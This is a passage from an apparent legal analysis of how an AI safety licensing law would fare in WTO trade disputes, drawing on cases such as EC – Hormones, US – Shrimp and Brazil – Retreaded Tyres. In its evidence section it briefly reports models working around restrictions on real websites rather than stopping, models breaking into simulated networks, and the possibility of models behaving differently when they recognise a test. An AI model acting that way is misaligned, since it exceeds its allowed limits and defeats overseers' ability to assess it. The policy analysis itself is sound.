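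Other measures lost because of how governments applied them, a problem governments could fix. Both successes came about this way. The United States lost over its shrimp import ban and its "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, revised both measures, and won the follow-up cases. A 2024 panel ruling, made after the count, follows the same pattern. It concerned EU rules that stopped palm oil fuels from counting towards renewable energy targets because of the risk of deforestation. FAO (2024), the United Nations food agency, reports that the panel found the measures valid but their design and implementation discriminatory. The EU had to adjust the rules but did not have to withdraw them, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO backs EU in deforestation case against Malaysia* (2024). A status report published by the WTO Center gives the agreed deadline for the changes as 1 January 2026. Rangel's method would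 record the ruling as another defeat. The WTO report records a dissent by one of the three panelists, who called the main measure a disguised restriction on trade.

Critics of the exceptions reasonably reply that real laws are compromises. The EU's ban on seal products passed the necessity test but failed under the chapeau, partly because it exempted hunting by Inuit and other indigenous communities. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (Meyer, 2022) argues that current tests constrain domestic politics too much, and that a measure should qualify if a permitted aim is its predominant motive. This would protect an AI law with a few concessions to local firms, but it would be difficult for panels to judge which of a parliament's motives was predominant.

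On balance, the count is a good reason not to rely on the general exceptions alone. It is a poor guide to how a carefully drafted AI law would fare, because neither success involved the exceptions for health or public order and the sample included no AI safety rules.

### The sample law against its alternatives

If the regulator has refused licences to a whole class of models and a panel has found a breach of market access, the importance of the regulator's aim should be easy to establish. Preventing mass deaths surely ranks in the highest category if preventing fraud and underage betting does.

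It is harder to show that a measure contributes to its goal. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the appeal judges said that a measure need not be indispensable but must make a material contribution, especially if it is as restrictive as an import ban. Rangel reports that every attempt that later failed the necessity test did so because judges doubted the measure's contribution. The state would therefore need evidence that its tests find dangerous capabilities, and evidence for each danger it names. Cases in which outside evaluators found something the developer had missed would be especially useful.

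The complaining state would then offer alternatives. The most obvious is to test models after release, which resembles the ordinary policing that defeated Korea's defence. This alternative fails if anyone can download a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. But a provider can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so for these models a limited release while testing continues is a serious alternative. The regulating state's best reply is that some harms need only one successful user, such as someone who keeps the instructions for making a pathogen after the model goes offline. This reply works well for weapons but badly for faulty medical advice, so if the law also claims to protect people from such advice, the state may have to concede that part.

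A complainant would also suggest that developers certify their own models, and would point out that the EU lets providers do their own testing. In *Korea – Beef* the judges noted that earlier panels had treated the practice of other jurisdictions as evidence that a milder measure was available. The state could answer that a developer competing with rivals has an incentive to run weak tests. That seems right, but the complainant could add random audits to its proposal, much like the "selective, but well-targeted, controls" that the judges recommended to Korea. Random audits make less sense for the dozen or so developers above the threshold than for 45,000 shops, because testing every model costs little more than testing some of them. So self-certification would probably not defeat the law.

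Recognizing foreign evaluators is a much stronger alternative. If a competent foreign body has already run the same tests with the same access, repeating them adds cost and little safety. A regulator that accepted only evaluators from its own country would probably lose on this point. The sample law requires only that evaluators be independent, so the regulator can keep the law defensible by approving foreign ones on their merits. Under the ruling on consultations, a complainant cannot insist that the state first negotiate a recognition agreement, and must identify foreign tests that already exist. A complainant could also propose that evaluators examine the code and weights on the developer's premises, which would give them the same information with less risk of theft. This would defeat a demand for copies but not the inspection itself.

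Liability for harm is the weakest of the commonly proposed alternatives to licensing. The panel in *Korea – Beef* accepted that fines can deter fraud if they exceed the profits from it. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and victims might never learn which model helped cause it. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, although insurers would also pay only after the damage was done. Liability could replace licensing for harms that are limited and easy to trace, but not for the worst ones.

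The 90-day wait is the part of the law most likely to fail the necessity test. A complainant could propose Anthropic's 14 days instead, or a wait that ends when the evaluators report. The state would then have to show what the extra time adds, and it may have no evidence of this.

The complainant would probably combine several proposals, such as a limited release, developer testing, audits and liability. A package is harder to dismiss than its parts because each part can cover gaps in the others. But the package must still protect as well as the law does, and it does not do so for downloadable models, because no part of it stops a dangerous model before release.

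### A very high level of protection

Most of these answers depend on how much risk the state will accept. The sample state could announce that it will accept no appreciable risk of a licensed model helping to cause mass deaths. An alternative must preserve the chosen level of protection, so any proposal that lets some dangerous models reach the public would then fail. That rules out relying on liability and, in most cases, on testing after release. Self-certification would also fail unless developers' tests are about as reliable as independent ones.

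But a panel does not have to take the announcement at face value. Korea claimed that it wanted to eliminate beef fraud. The judges thought this unlikely, because it would probably have required a ban on all imported beef, so they assessed the alternatives against the more modest goal of reducing fraud considerably. The sample law allows models just below the threshold to be released without any tests. If some of those models could also help to make weapons, the complainant can argue that the state tolerates the risk. The judges also cited a caveat from an earlier case that the level of enforcement must be the same for foreign and domestic products.

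Choosing a very high level of protection also makes it harder to show that the tests are good enough. If they miss many dangerous capabilities, the state cannot easily explain why it licenses any models. If nobody knows how many they miss, scientific uncertainty becomes part of the dispute. An outright ban avoids this problem. In *US – Gambling* the judges accepted that a complete prohibition necessarily contributes to its aim. So a state may find it easier to prove that a ban works than that a moderate licensing system does, even though a ban restricts trade much more.

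Setting a high level of protection also doesn't help a state against alternatives that protect equally well. Foreign evaluators who run the same tests, inspection on the developer's premises, and a waiting period that ends when the evaluators report all remain available alternatives, even if the state demands near-zero risk. A state that defeats every alternative must still satisfy the chapeau, which the American ban failed to do.

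A narrower goal may be easier to defend. The state could say in the law that it will not license any model that gives substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for that, and the regulator can apply the same standard to local developers and older models.

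## Precaution when the evidence is incomplete

A panel compares a safety law with milder alternatives only after the state has shown that there is a danger. The sample law's fifth provision makes this hard to show, because it lets the regulator refuse a licence when nobody yet knows how dangerous the model is. When harm is uncertain, WTO judges have insisted on a risk assessment in disputes about food, animals and plants, but have accepted any sound evidence that a risk exists under the health exception.

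Only the general exceptions cover AI services today. Meltzer's proposal for trade agreements would extend something like the food rules to AI, and those rules include a provision specifically for cases where the evidence is insufficient.

### Hormones in beef

The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) governs rules against pests, diseases and contaminated food. Article 2.2 forbids members to maintain such rules without sufficient scientific evidence, and Article 5.1 requires them to base the rules on a risk assessment. A member may aim for more protection than international standards provide, but it still needs the assessment.

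The European Communities (EC) banned meat from cattle that farmers had treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the WTO's appeal judges set a test that looks generous to regulators. A risk assessment has to evaluate the "potential" for harm, which the judges took to mean that harm is possible rather than probable, and it doesn't have to show any minimum level of risk. A state can rely on an assessment by another country or an international body. It can also follow qualified scientists who disagree with the majority, especially if lives are at stake. The assessment must still reasonably support the measure. The complaining state must first present a credible case that no adequate assessment exists, whereas a state that pleads a general exception carries the burden of proof.

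The EC lost anyway, because its evidence of harm did not come from research on hormone residues in meat. The studies of hormones in meat concluded that they were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Other studies showed that hormones can cause cancer, but did not look at residues. One expert, Dr Lucier, estimated that one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating treated meat. The judges calculated that this could mean up to 371 cancers in the EU, apparently by applying the rate to men as well. They did not object that the number was small, but gave the estimate little weight because it was not based on research on residues, which other scientists had done.

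The EC had a better argument about misuse, which was that farmers might inject too much hormone and inspectors might not catch them. The lower panel had refused to consider this, but the appeal judges said that a risk assessment can cover abuse and weak enforcement, because what matters is harm "in the real world where people live and work and die". This helps AI regulators, since many of the dangers they worry about come from what users do with a model. The EC's argument still failed because it had only mentioned abuse without assessing it.

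The sixth hormone, MGA, is a more worrying precedent. The panel had almost no evidence about it, and the United States and Canada declined to submit the studies they knew of because they were confidential and belonged to companies. The judges still upheld the finding that the EC had no risk assessment for MGA. A state can therefore lose a case over a product when the other side holds the safety data, and AI developers hold most of the data about their models.

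### Provisional measures and the duty to keep looking

The EC chose not to rely on Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which lets a state provisionally adopt a measure based on "available pertinent information" when evidence is insufficient. The state must also seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period (text reproduced in Prevost, 2005).

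In *Japan – Apples* (2003), the appeal judges held that evidence is "insufficient" only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. If scientists have studied a danger thoroughly and still disagree, the evidence is uncertain but not insufficient, and the state has to justify its measure in the ordinary way. Vecchione argues in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* that defending states must in effect prove a gap in knowledge, and that this has prevented any application of the precautionary principle at the WTO. In *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making*, Mercurio and Shao (2010) take the milder view that the judges have balanced a state's freedom to be cautious against its duties of transparency and non-discrimination, though not very smoothly. Vecchione probably goes too far, because a state can document a gap by listing the questions that existing studies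 leave open, though it does need to produce that list.

How long a provisional measure may last depends on how hard the missing information is to get. In a 1999 case about Japan's testing of imported fruit, the judges thought that nearly four years without a review was too long, because Japan could have collected the information fairly easily. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, points out that the case law is less clear about the remedy when a state takes a valid provisional measure and then refuses to do the research. The state has the duty to keep looking for evidence, but under the sample law the developer has to supply most of it, so the regulator would need to show that it had at least asked for the right information.

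### *EC – Biotech* and the cost of not deciding

The EC approved no genetically modified products between June 1999 and August 2003, though it had never formally decided to stop. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, a group of five member states, the European Commission or both held up applications by acting or failing to act. When the United States, Canada and Argentina complained, the EC denied that a moratorium existed. The panel found that one did, and that it had caused "undue delay" in approvals, which the SPS Agreement forbids (WTO, 2006). The panel's interim report had found such delays for 24 of 27 individual products, according to the trade law blog post *From 800 pages to 1* (2006).

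Nobody disputed the EC's right to consider the risks. The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision that did not require a risk assessment, so it did not have to decide whether the fears about genetically modified crops were reasonable. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, calls this surprising because the moratorium amounted to a ban on selling all biotech products. The criticism seems to describe what happened accurately. But the panel's approach has one advantage for regulators, since a state condemned for delay can still refuse the product if it has grounds.

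The panel also said that complex or evolving science does not in itself justify postponing a decision. A regulator that lacks evidence can refuse an application, approve it with conditions or adopt a provisional measure, but it has to decide. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* recounts that the panel also rejected provisional bans that several EC member states had adopted on particular products. The member states could not use Article 5.7 because the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment, and the EC's own scientific committees had already carried some out.

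An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position by telling every applicant that it will decide once the science of testing models has matured. The SPS Agreement would not apply, but the GATS duty to decide complete applications within a reasonable time could apply, and a panel would probably look to *EC – Biotech* for guidance on what is reasonable.

### Asbestos and minority opinions

The general exceptions do not mention risk assessments. After France banned asbestos in 1996, Canada, which exported it, challenged the ban at the WTO. In 2001 the Appellate Body held that a state defending a health measure does not have to quantify the risk. It also held that the state need not follow the majority of scientists and may rely in good faith on "a divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". The GATS exception for life and health uses the same words as the GATT one, so a panel would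 very likely apply both points to services.

But the French case did not depend on a minority opinion. International bodies had recognised this type of asbestos as a carcinogen since 1977, and the experts told the panel that almost everyone who gets the cancers concerned dies of them. In a separate statement in the WTO report, one of the three appeal judges called the evidence "practically overwhelming". The remark about minority opinions gives states wide latitude, but France would have won without it. A state whose whole case rested on a few dissenting scientists would depend on the remark much more.

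The asbestos ruling also shows that evidence of danger can help before any exception comes into play. The judges held that a fibre known to cause cancer is physically very different from its substitutes, and that Canada had not proved the two to be "like" products, so there was no discrimination to excuse. A state could likewise argue that an AI model that gives real help with weapons is not "like" one that does not, and the complaining state would then have to prove that customers treat them as competitors. This argument works only for a demonstrated danger, because a regulator that does not know whether a model is dangerous can't show that it is different.

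The general exceptions in the GATT and the GATS contain nothing like Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement. A state that relies on them has no express duty to do more research or review its measure, but it also gets no special allowance for missing evidence.

### The argument that states must regulate

Some lawyers think precaution is a duty as well as a defence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the danger that AI might cause human extinction. Their argument has roughly five premises:

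1. Advanced AI might escape human control and destroy humanity. Scientists disagree about how likely this is, but the probability is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, as the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment puts it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
3. The principle is part of general international law and covers health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
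4. It requires states to act, and does not merely allow them to.
5. The human right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create, even if the threats are uncertain and not imminent.

If all this is right, a government that leaves AI development unregulated is breaking the law. The first three premises alone would support a weaker conclusion, that precaution justifies AI rules even if it does not require them, and that it can "help shield" states from claims under trade and investment law.

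The first premise is modest and hard to reject, but the third is weaker. In *EC – Hormones* the EC claimed that the precautionary principle was already customary law. The United States called it an "approach", and the judges declined to settle the question. The *EC – Biotech* panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general principle. Druzin and colleagues cite both statements but give more weight to the many environmental treaties that contain the principle and to its spread into public health. These show that states often agree to precaution, but they are weaker evidence that it binds states that have not agreed to it, on a subject that none of the treaties mentions.

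The best authority for the fourth premise is a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining. In it, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state's duty of care applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The opinion concerned states that sponsor mining companies under a treaty regime, which is quite different from AI. Druzin and colleagues accept that it remains unclear what obligations the precautionary principle creates.

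The fifth premise has better support, though one of its cases can also be used against it. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the United Nations Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead, but it found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. The decision is therefore a bigger problem for someone who thinks dangerous AI is 15 years away than for someone who thinks it is two years away.

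Even if every premise holds, the argument is of limited use to a trade defendant. The judges in *EC – Hormones* held that precaution does not override the duty to base measures on a risk assessment, and Druzin and colleagues agree that it does not relieve states of their trade and investment obligations. A panel also might not use other treaties to interpret the WTO's. The *EC – Biotech* panel thought it had to take them into account only if they bound every WTO member. Most importantly, a duty to protect people from AI leaves the choice of means to the state, so it would be hard to show that international law required a 90-day wait if a 14-day wait, or some other rule, would also fulfil the duty.

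Precaution can affect how a panel reads the evidence, which could matter in a close case. In EC–Hormones, the WTO Appellate Body said that panels should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act prudently when the harm could be irreversible.

Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that their products are safe, because the developers have the information. A state can write that into its own law, as the sample law more or less does, but this doesn't change who has to prove what before a panel. In 2010, the International Court of Justice refused to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof in a dispute about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay.

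Critics object that AI's benefits are certain and its catastrophic risks speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This seems a fair reply in general. But the Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures, so a state that appeals to precaution still has to answer questions about whether cheaper measures would give the same protection.

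### What a regulator could put before a panel in late 2026

Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on surveys and warnings, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. AI regulators now have much more specific evidence.

The best evidence concerns capabilities. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. This evidence concerns particular models, a particular danger and a way the harm could happen, which is the kind of evidence the EC lacked in the hormones case. A complaining state would point out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models extra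 access. The first objection is weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can often remove the safeguards. For a model that runs on its developer's servers, the regulator would want a second test with the safeguards on.

Incident reports are more realistic but so far less alarming. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Mostly, the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Such incidents show that models sometimes ignore limits, but they fall far short of showing that models could cause mass deaths, and a panel would ask how one could lead to the other.

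Experts disagree, and some very well-qualified ones are worried. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Under the asbestos ruling, a state may act on an opinion like this. But it has the same weakness as Dr Lucier's estimate, because it is a judgement about AI in general and is not based on a study of the model the regulator is assessing.

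Probably the most useful document is a review published in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm because they were misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

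Both sides could quote METR's review. The complaining state would say that an independent reviewer thought the risk was low. It would add that science can never rule out every danger, and that the judges in the hormones case refused to count purely theoretical uncertainty as a risk. The defending state would answer that METR found specific faults in a specific safety case, which is more than theoretical doubt. Those findings are also close to what Vecchione says defendants struggle to produce, which is evidence that the evidence is insufficient.

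The material would probably qualify as a risk assessment for cyberattacks if the regulator wrote it up for the model concerned and addressed the artificial test conditions. It would probably not qualify for loss of control, where the regulator has a plausible mechanism, some minor incidents and divided experts, but no study that evaluates a given model's potential for catastrophe. That evidence fits the conditions for a provisional measure much better than those for a permanent one. METR's review also relied partly on examples withheld from the public version. A regulator that can't see such examples can't present them to a panel, which is the problem the EC had with MGA.

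### A refused licence with and without a review date

Suppose a foreign developer applies for a licence to release a model that it will run on its own servers. Evaluators find that the model can attack simulated networks, but its safeguards block most attempts to use it that way. They can't tell whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The regulator refuses the licence and those for several similar models, and the developer's government proves that the refusals breach market access commitments.

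If the state sets no end date for its refusal and cites only incomplete evidence, it has a weak case under SPS-style rules. The cyber evidence suggests that the safeguards mostly work, so it does not clearly support a refusal. There is no risk assessment for misalignment, and the state cannot call the measure provisional if it has no plan to learn more.

A government would do somewhat better under the general exceptions, because they do not oblige it to review its decision. But it must still prove that there is a risk to life, and being unable to tell whether there is one is weak proof. Its best hope would be a carve-out for AI safety modelled on the financial one. White & Case notes that the United States told the panel in *Argentina – Financial Services* that "prudential measures" include "precautionary measures". The panel allowed such measures to stay in place as long as the circumstances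 that led to them.

Suppose the regulator refuses for six months, names the two tests it still needs, asks the developer for access to run them, and promises a new decision at the end. This closely follows Article 5.7, because the evidence is insufficient for an assessment, the regulator has some pertinent information from the METR review and its own evaluators, it is seeking more, and it has set a date. The refusal is also easier to defend under the general exceptions, because it restricts trade less than an open-ended one and the list of missing tests is evidence of good faith.

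Six months is shorter than the nearly four years in the Japanese fruit case, but developers replace their models so quickly that a two-year refusal would keep most models off the market for good.

A review date has drawbacks. The tests may still be inconclusive after the six months, and the regulator will be under pressure to grant the licence. It can refuse again, since Article 5.7 requires a review and not an approval, but a second refusal needs fresh reasons, and a fifth refusal would look like the EC's moratorium. A developer might also withhold access, hoping the regulator will run out of time. The regulator can deal with this by starting the six months only when the developer has handed over what the tests require. It should also commission some research of its own, or rely on another country's, to show that it did not simply wait for the company.

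## Good faith and the ban on arbitrary discrimination

A safety rule that passes the necessity test can still fail because of how the state applies it. The American betting ban failed for this reason under the chapeau, or opening paragraph, of GATS Article XIV. WTO judges connect the chapeau with good faith, a term that has at least three meanings in treaty law.

### Three meanings of good faith

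Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. A government that passed a neutral licensing law but told its officials to leave foreign applications until last would not be performing its commitments in good faith.

Article 31 requires anyone who interprets the treaty, including a panel, to do so in good faith. This rules out readings that make a promise meaningless. For example, a state that has promised to admit foreign suppliers can't claim that it meant only the ones it had already admitted.

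The ban on abuse of rights, or *abus de droit*, prohibits a state from exercising a right unreasonably, at the expense of other states' treaty rights. This includes the right to rely on an exception. In *US – Shrimp*, the WTO appeal judges called the chapeau "but one expression of the principle of good faith" and explained it mainly by the ban on abuse (*United States*, 1998). If states could use exceptions however they liked, their commitments would become optional, but if panels read the chapeau too strictly, the exceptions would become useless. The judges said the right balance depends on the type of measure and the facts of the case, which leaves panels a lot of discretion.

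The first American draft of the general exceptions, in 1946, had no conditions in its chapeau. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg warned that governments often misused health rules to protect their own producers indirectly, and Britain proposed a condition to prevent such abuse.

### Application and aim

The GATS chapeau, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, covers discrimination "between countries where like conditions prevail". The GATT chapeau has "same conditions" instead. This probably makes little difference, so the cases about goods are a good guide to services. The discrimination can be between two exporting countries or between an exporting country and the regulating state.

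A panel considers the chapeau only after it has accepted the measure's aim. In *US – Shrimp*, the United States argued that discrimination is justifiable whenever the aim explains it. The judges rejected this because it would have made the chapeau's standards pointless. They looked instead at how the state applied the measure, which includes both the detailed rules in the text and what officials do in practice. A measure can therefore fail because of a bad exemption in the statute, however carefully the regulator acts, or because officials apply a good statute carelessly.

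### *US – Shrimp*

Shrimp nets also catch sea turtles, many of which die. In 1987 the United States began to require its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the net. In 1989 Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught with harmful technology unless the United States had certified the exporting country. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained in 1996.

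The judges accepted that the ban related to conservation and noted that American fishermen had to follow similar rules. It failed under the chapeau because of several features that they weighed together:

- Officials certified only countries whose programme was essentially the same as the American one. In practice they ignored other steps a country took to protect turtles, and never asked whether the American programme suited its waters.
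- The United States refused shrimp caught with the devices if they came from the waters of an uncertified country. The judges found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles.
- The United States negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious effort to negotiate with the four complainants before the ban hit them. Section 609 itself told the government to seek such agreements.
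- Fourteen countries around the Caribbean and western Atlantic had three years to adapt, and received more help with the technology. All the others had four months.

The United States pointed out that an American court had set the four-month deadline, but the judges replied that a state is also responsible for what its courts do.

The judges also found the discrimination arbitrary, partly because the standard was rigid and the procedure was poor. A country that applied for certification had no formal chance to answer arguments against it. If officials refused, they did not notify the country or give reasons, and the country could not appeal. The judges thought that a state relying on an exception should meet especially strict standards of due process, because it is suspending other states' treaty rights.

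The United States kept Section 609 and the import ban, but issued new guidelines in July 1999 and began negotiating in Asia. Malaysia complained again and lost. The table compares the two versions using facts from the second appeal report, the WTO's *United States* (2001).

| Feature | Measure in 1996 | Revised measure |
|---|---|---|
| Import ban | In force worldwide | Still in force |
| Standard for certification | Essentially the American programme | A programme of comparable effectiveness, with or without the devices |
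| Shrimp caught with the devices in uncertified countries' waters | Banned | Allowed |
| Negotiations | Serious only in the Americas | Comparable efforts in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia |
| Refusals | No notice, reasons or appeal | Notice with reasons, suggested steps and a chance to send more information |

Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude a treaty before it could ban imports. The judges disagreed, since any country in the negotiations would then have had a veto over the American law. The United States only had to make comparable efforts to negotiate with each group of countries, and its ban stayed lawful as long as it kept making serious efforts. Malaysia also objected that the United States had set the standard unilaterally, but the judges said this is true of many measures that the exceptions cover.

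It is unclear how far the duty to negotiate extends to AI. The judges in *US – Gambling* did not require the United States to negotiate before its ban could count as necessary. The ruling in the shrimp dispute relied on the instruction in Section 609 and on several international documents that favour cooperation over migratory species, and AI has no comparable body of treaties. But the judges in that dispute also objected to negotiating seriously with some countries while ignoring others, and that objection is not specific to migratory species.

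### *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres*

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new tread, because they wear out sooner than new ones. Piles of waste tyres catch fire, and mosquitoes that carry disease breed in them. The European Communities complained about the ban in June 2005, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*. In December 2007 the appeal judges agreed that the ban was necessary to protect health, but Brazil lost because the ban had two gaps.

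Brazil's ban on importing retreaded tyres had two gaps. Brazil exempted certain retreaded tyres from countries in MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc, because Uruguay had challenged the ban before a MERCOSUR tribunal and won. Brazilian courts also allowed local companies to import used tyres and retread them in Brazil, while a European company could not retread the same tyres itself and export them to Brazil.

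The lower panel had excused the MERCOSUR exemption because few tyres came in under it, but faulted the court orders because they had let in enough tyres to undermine the ban. The appeal judges rejected this focus on quantity. According to the WTO report on the appeal, discrimination is arbitrary or unjustifiable if the reason for it has no rational connection to the measure's aim, or goes against that aim "to however small a degree". Brazil had a sensible reason to obey the tribunal, but that reason had nothing to do with mosquitoes or fires. The judges also noted that Brazil had chosen not to argue before the MERCOSUR tribunal that the ban protected health.

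A government can act sincerely and still fail the test of good faith in this sense. The European Communities did not dispute on appeal that Brazil had adopted the ban to protect health and the environment, and Brazil had created both gaps in the ban by obeying courts and tribunals. Yet the judges treated the result as an abuse of the exception.

*AB in Tyres and the Chapeau Jurisprudence* (2007), a post on a trade law blog, points out that the *Tyres* ruling was the first in which the Appellate Body said a measure's objective should count in the chapeau analysis. This can be reconciled with its refusal in *US – Shrimp* to let a measure's aim justify discrimination, though the two rulings seem to conflict. A good aim doesn't excuse discrimination, but the reason for treating one country worse than another has to serve that aim.

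The tyre ruling is strict, since most laws contain some concession made for reasons unrelated to their purpose. The lower panel's approach would have given regulators more leeway, but panels would have had to decide how many tyres were too many, and import volumes change from year to year. The appeal judges accepted that the effects of discrimination may be relevant in some cases. For AI, strictness makes sense where one exempted model could cause the catastrophe the law is meant to prevent, but it is harder to defend where the exemption covers a few weak models.

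### Whether an AI threshold discriminates

The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China. Nagrath cites 2024 counts of 40 American foundation models (large general-purpose models), 14 Chinese and 3 European. In every other country, almost any rule with a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary software companies will therefore apply mainly to foreign developers.

Under the GATS, as under the USMCA, the argument that this is de facto discrimination depends on whether models on either side of the line compete with each other. The state cannot respond at this stage that the foreign models are more dangerous, because the appeal judges in *Argentina – Financial Services* left such reasons to the exceptions, as Third World Network also reported. IATP's *MFN and the GATS* explains that the appeal judges in a dispute over bananas held that the duty of most-favoured-nation treatment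 also covers de facto discrimination. Lighter rules for a rival from a third country could therefore also be a breach.

The state would reply that the threshold is based on capability, since most foreign developers also fall below it. The United States made a similar argument as a third party in the palm oil disputes, where it said that a rule doesn't discriminate merely because it harms imports, if something unrelated to foreign origin explains the harm. The state could cite this argument against the United States, although it concerned technical rules for goods and does not bind a panel on services.

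A complaining state would have a good chance of proving a breach of national treatment if it could show that models on either side of the threshold compete. But the judges said in *US – Shrimp* that the discrimination in the chapeau differs in "nature and quality" from the discrimination that breaches the treaty. A threshold can therefore breach national treatment and still satisfy the chapeau if the danger of the models explains where it is set. The regulating state would have to justify the threshold itself because, under the WTO appeal report in the Argentine case, a defence must cover the same aspects of the measure that caused the breach. Evidence that testing AI is generally wise would not be enough.

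### Three versions of the sample law

The sample licensing law applies to models above a capability threshold. The state could instead base the licence requirement on computing power or revenue, or keep the capability threshold and exempt its own start-ups.

Suppose the law requires a licence for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations of computing power, the figure in the EU AI Act. This is easy to measure, and a developer knows before release whether it needs a licence. More computing power usually makes a model more capable, so the threshold is rationally connected to the danger. But developers learn to do more with the same computing power, so after two years a domestic model below the threshold might match a foreign one above it. The danger would then no longer explain why only the foreign developer needs a licence.

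The palm oil ruling is the closest precedent. The EU treated a biofuel crop as high-risk if its growing area had expanded quickly since 2008 and more than 10% of the expansion was on forests or wetlands. Only palm oil met both criteria, and most of the burden fell on Indonesia and Malaysia. The panel accepted these criteria, but according to the WTO report, the EU failed under the chapeau because it did not review its data in time and its scheme for certifying low-risk palm oil was deficient. A panel could likewise accept a computing threshold if the regulator reviewed it regularly. The regulator should also be able to cover a dangerous model below the threshold and exempt a harmless one above it.

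Suppose instead that the law covers only developers with worldwide revenue above $10 billion. The state might say that small firms can't afford the tests. This concern is reasonable but unrelated to how dangerous a model is, since a small firm's model could help someone make a weapon as easily as a large firm's. The threshold would also cover a weak model from a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. This version would probably fail under the reasoning in *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres*.

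Size matters more for some other harms. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does more damage if millions of people use it, so the state could defend a threshold based on the number of users in the country. If the state is only worried about the cost to small firms, it could apply the rule to every dangerous model and charge small firms lower testing fees, whatever their nationality.

**An exemption for domestic start-ups** is almost certain to fail. It discriminates openly by origin, and its obvious purpose, helping local companies grow, works against safety. The state could argue that its start-ups have few users, but so do many foreign ones. Under the tyre ruling, showing that only one start-up had used the exemption would not help much. Offering it to foreign start-ups on the same terms would remove the open discrimination, but the state would still have to explain why a powerful model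 is less dangerous when a start-up makes it.

A court or tribunal can also force a state to grant a discriminatory exemption. A national court might order the regulator to let a local developer release its model while it appeals against a refusal, or a regional trade tribunal might rule that the law can't apply to a neighbouring country's firms. The state would be responsible for the resulting discrimination either way. Parliament could reduce the risk by requiring courts to treat requests from foreign and domestic developers alike. A government sued in a regional tribunal should raise safety as a defence there, which Brazil failed to do.

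### Conduct that shows good faith

A regulator can do a lot to help its state's defence before any dispute begins. It should publish the threshold, the tests and the passing score early enough for developers to prepare. Inviting comments on the drafts is also safer. In the palm oil dispute, the panel found that the EU had failed to notify its proposals and to run a proper comment process. Those duties come from an agreement on goods, but the sample state would have little reason to refuse comments on a licensing law.

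Equal access to testing matters as much as equal rules. If the country has only two qualified evaluators and both are busy with local developers, foreign firms will wait months for a test the law lets them take at any time. The regulator could put all applications in one queue and publish the waiting times. If the state gives some countries' developers longer to comply, or more technical help, it should offer the same to the others. In the shrimp case, the United States gave some countries three years to comply and others only four months, which counted heavily against it.

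A state has to consult other countries even-handedly. Suppose the sample state negotiates with the United States about accepting American safety tests but never contacts China. Chinese developers would have a complaint much like Thailand's in the shrimp case. The state doesn't have to reach an agreement with China, but it should make a comparable effort. If it has security reasons for refusing to talk, it will need a different exception. The panel in the second shrimp case suggested that a rich and powerful state should make greater efforts, but the appeal judges disagreed because good faith applies to all members equally. A small state therefore probably can't excuse uneven negotiations by saying it has too few diplomats.

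The change the sample law most needs is a way to recognize foreign regimes. It requires the same independent tests of every developer, whatever the developer's own government already requires. The shrimp rulings suggest that the regulator should ask whether a foreign regime is comparably effective, even if it works differently. For example, a foreign government might place evaluators permanently inside its laboratories and require only a 14-day wait between models. That could control the risk as well as one round of testing and a 90-day wait, and the regulator should at least consider the evidence. The regulator does not have to write a special rule for each country, since the judges accepted general guidelines that let American officials take local conditions into account.

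The regulator should check what a foreign regime achieves before accepting it, which Argentina did not do with its list. Article VII of the GATS also forbids states from using recognition to discriminate between countries.

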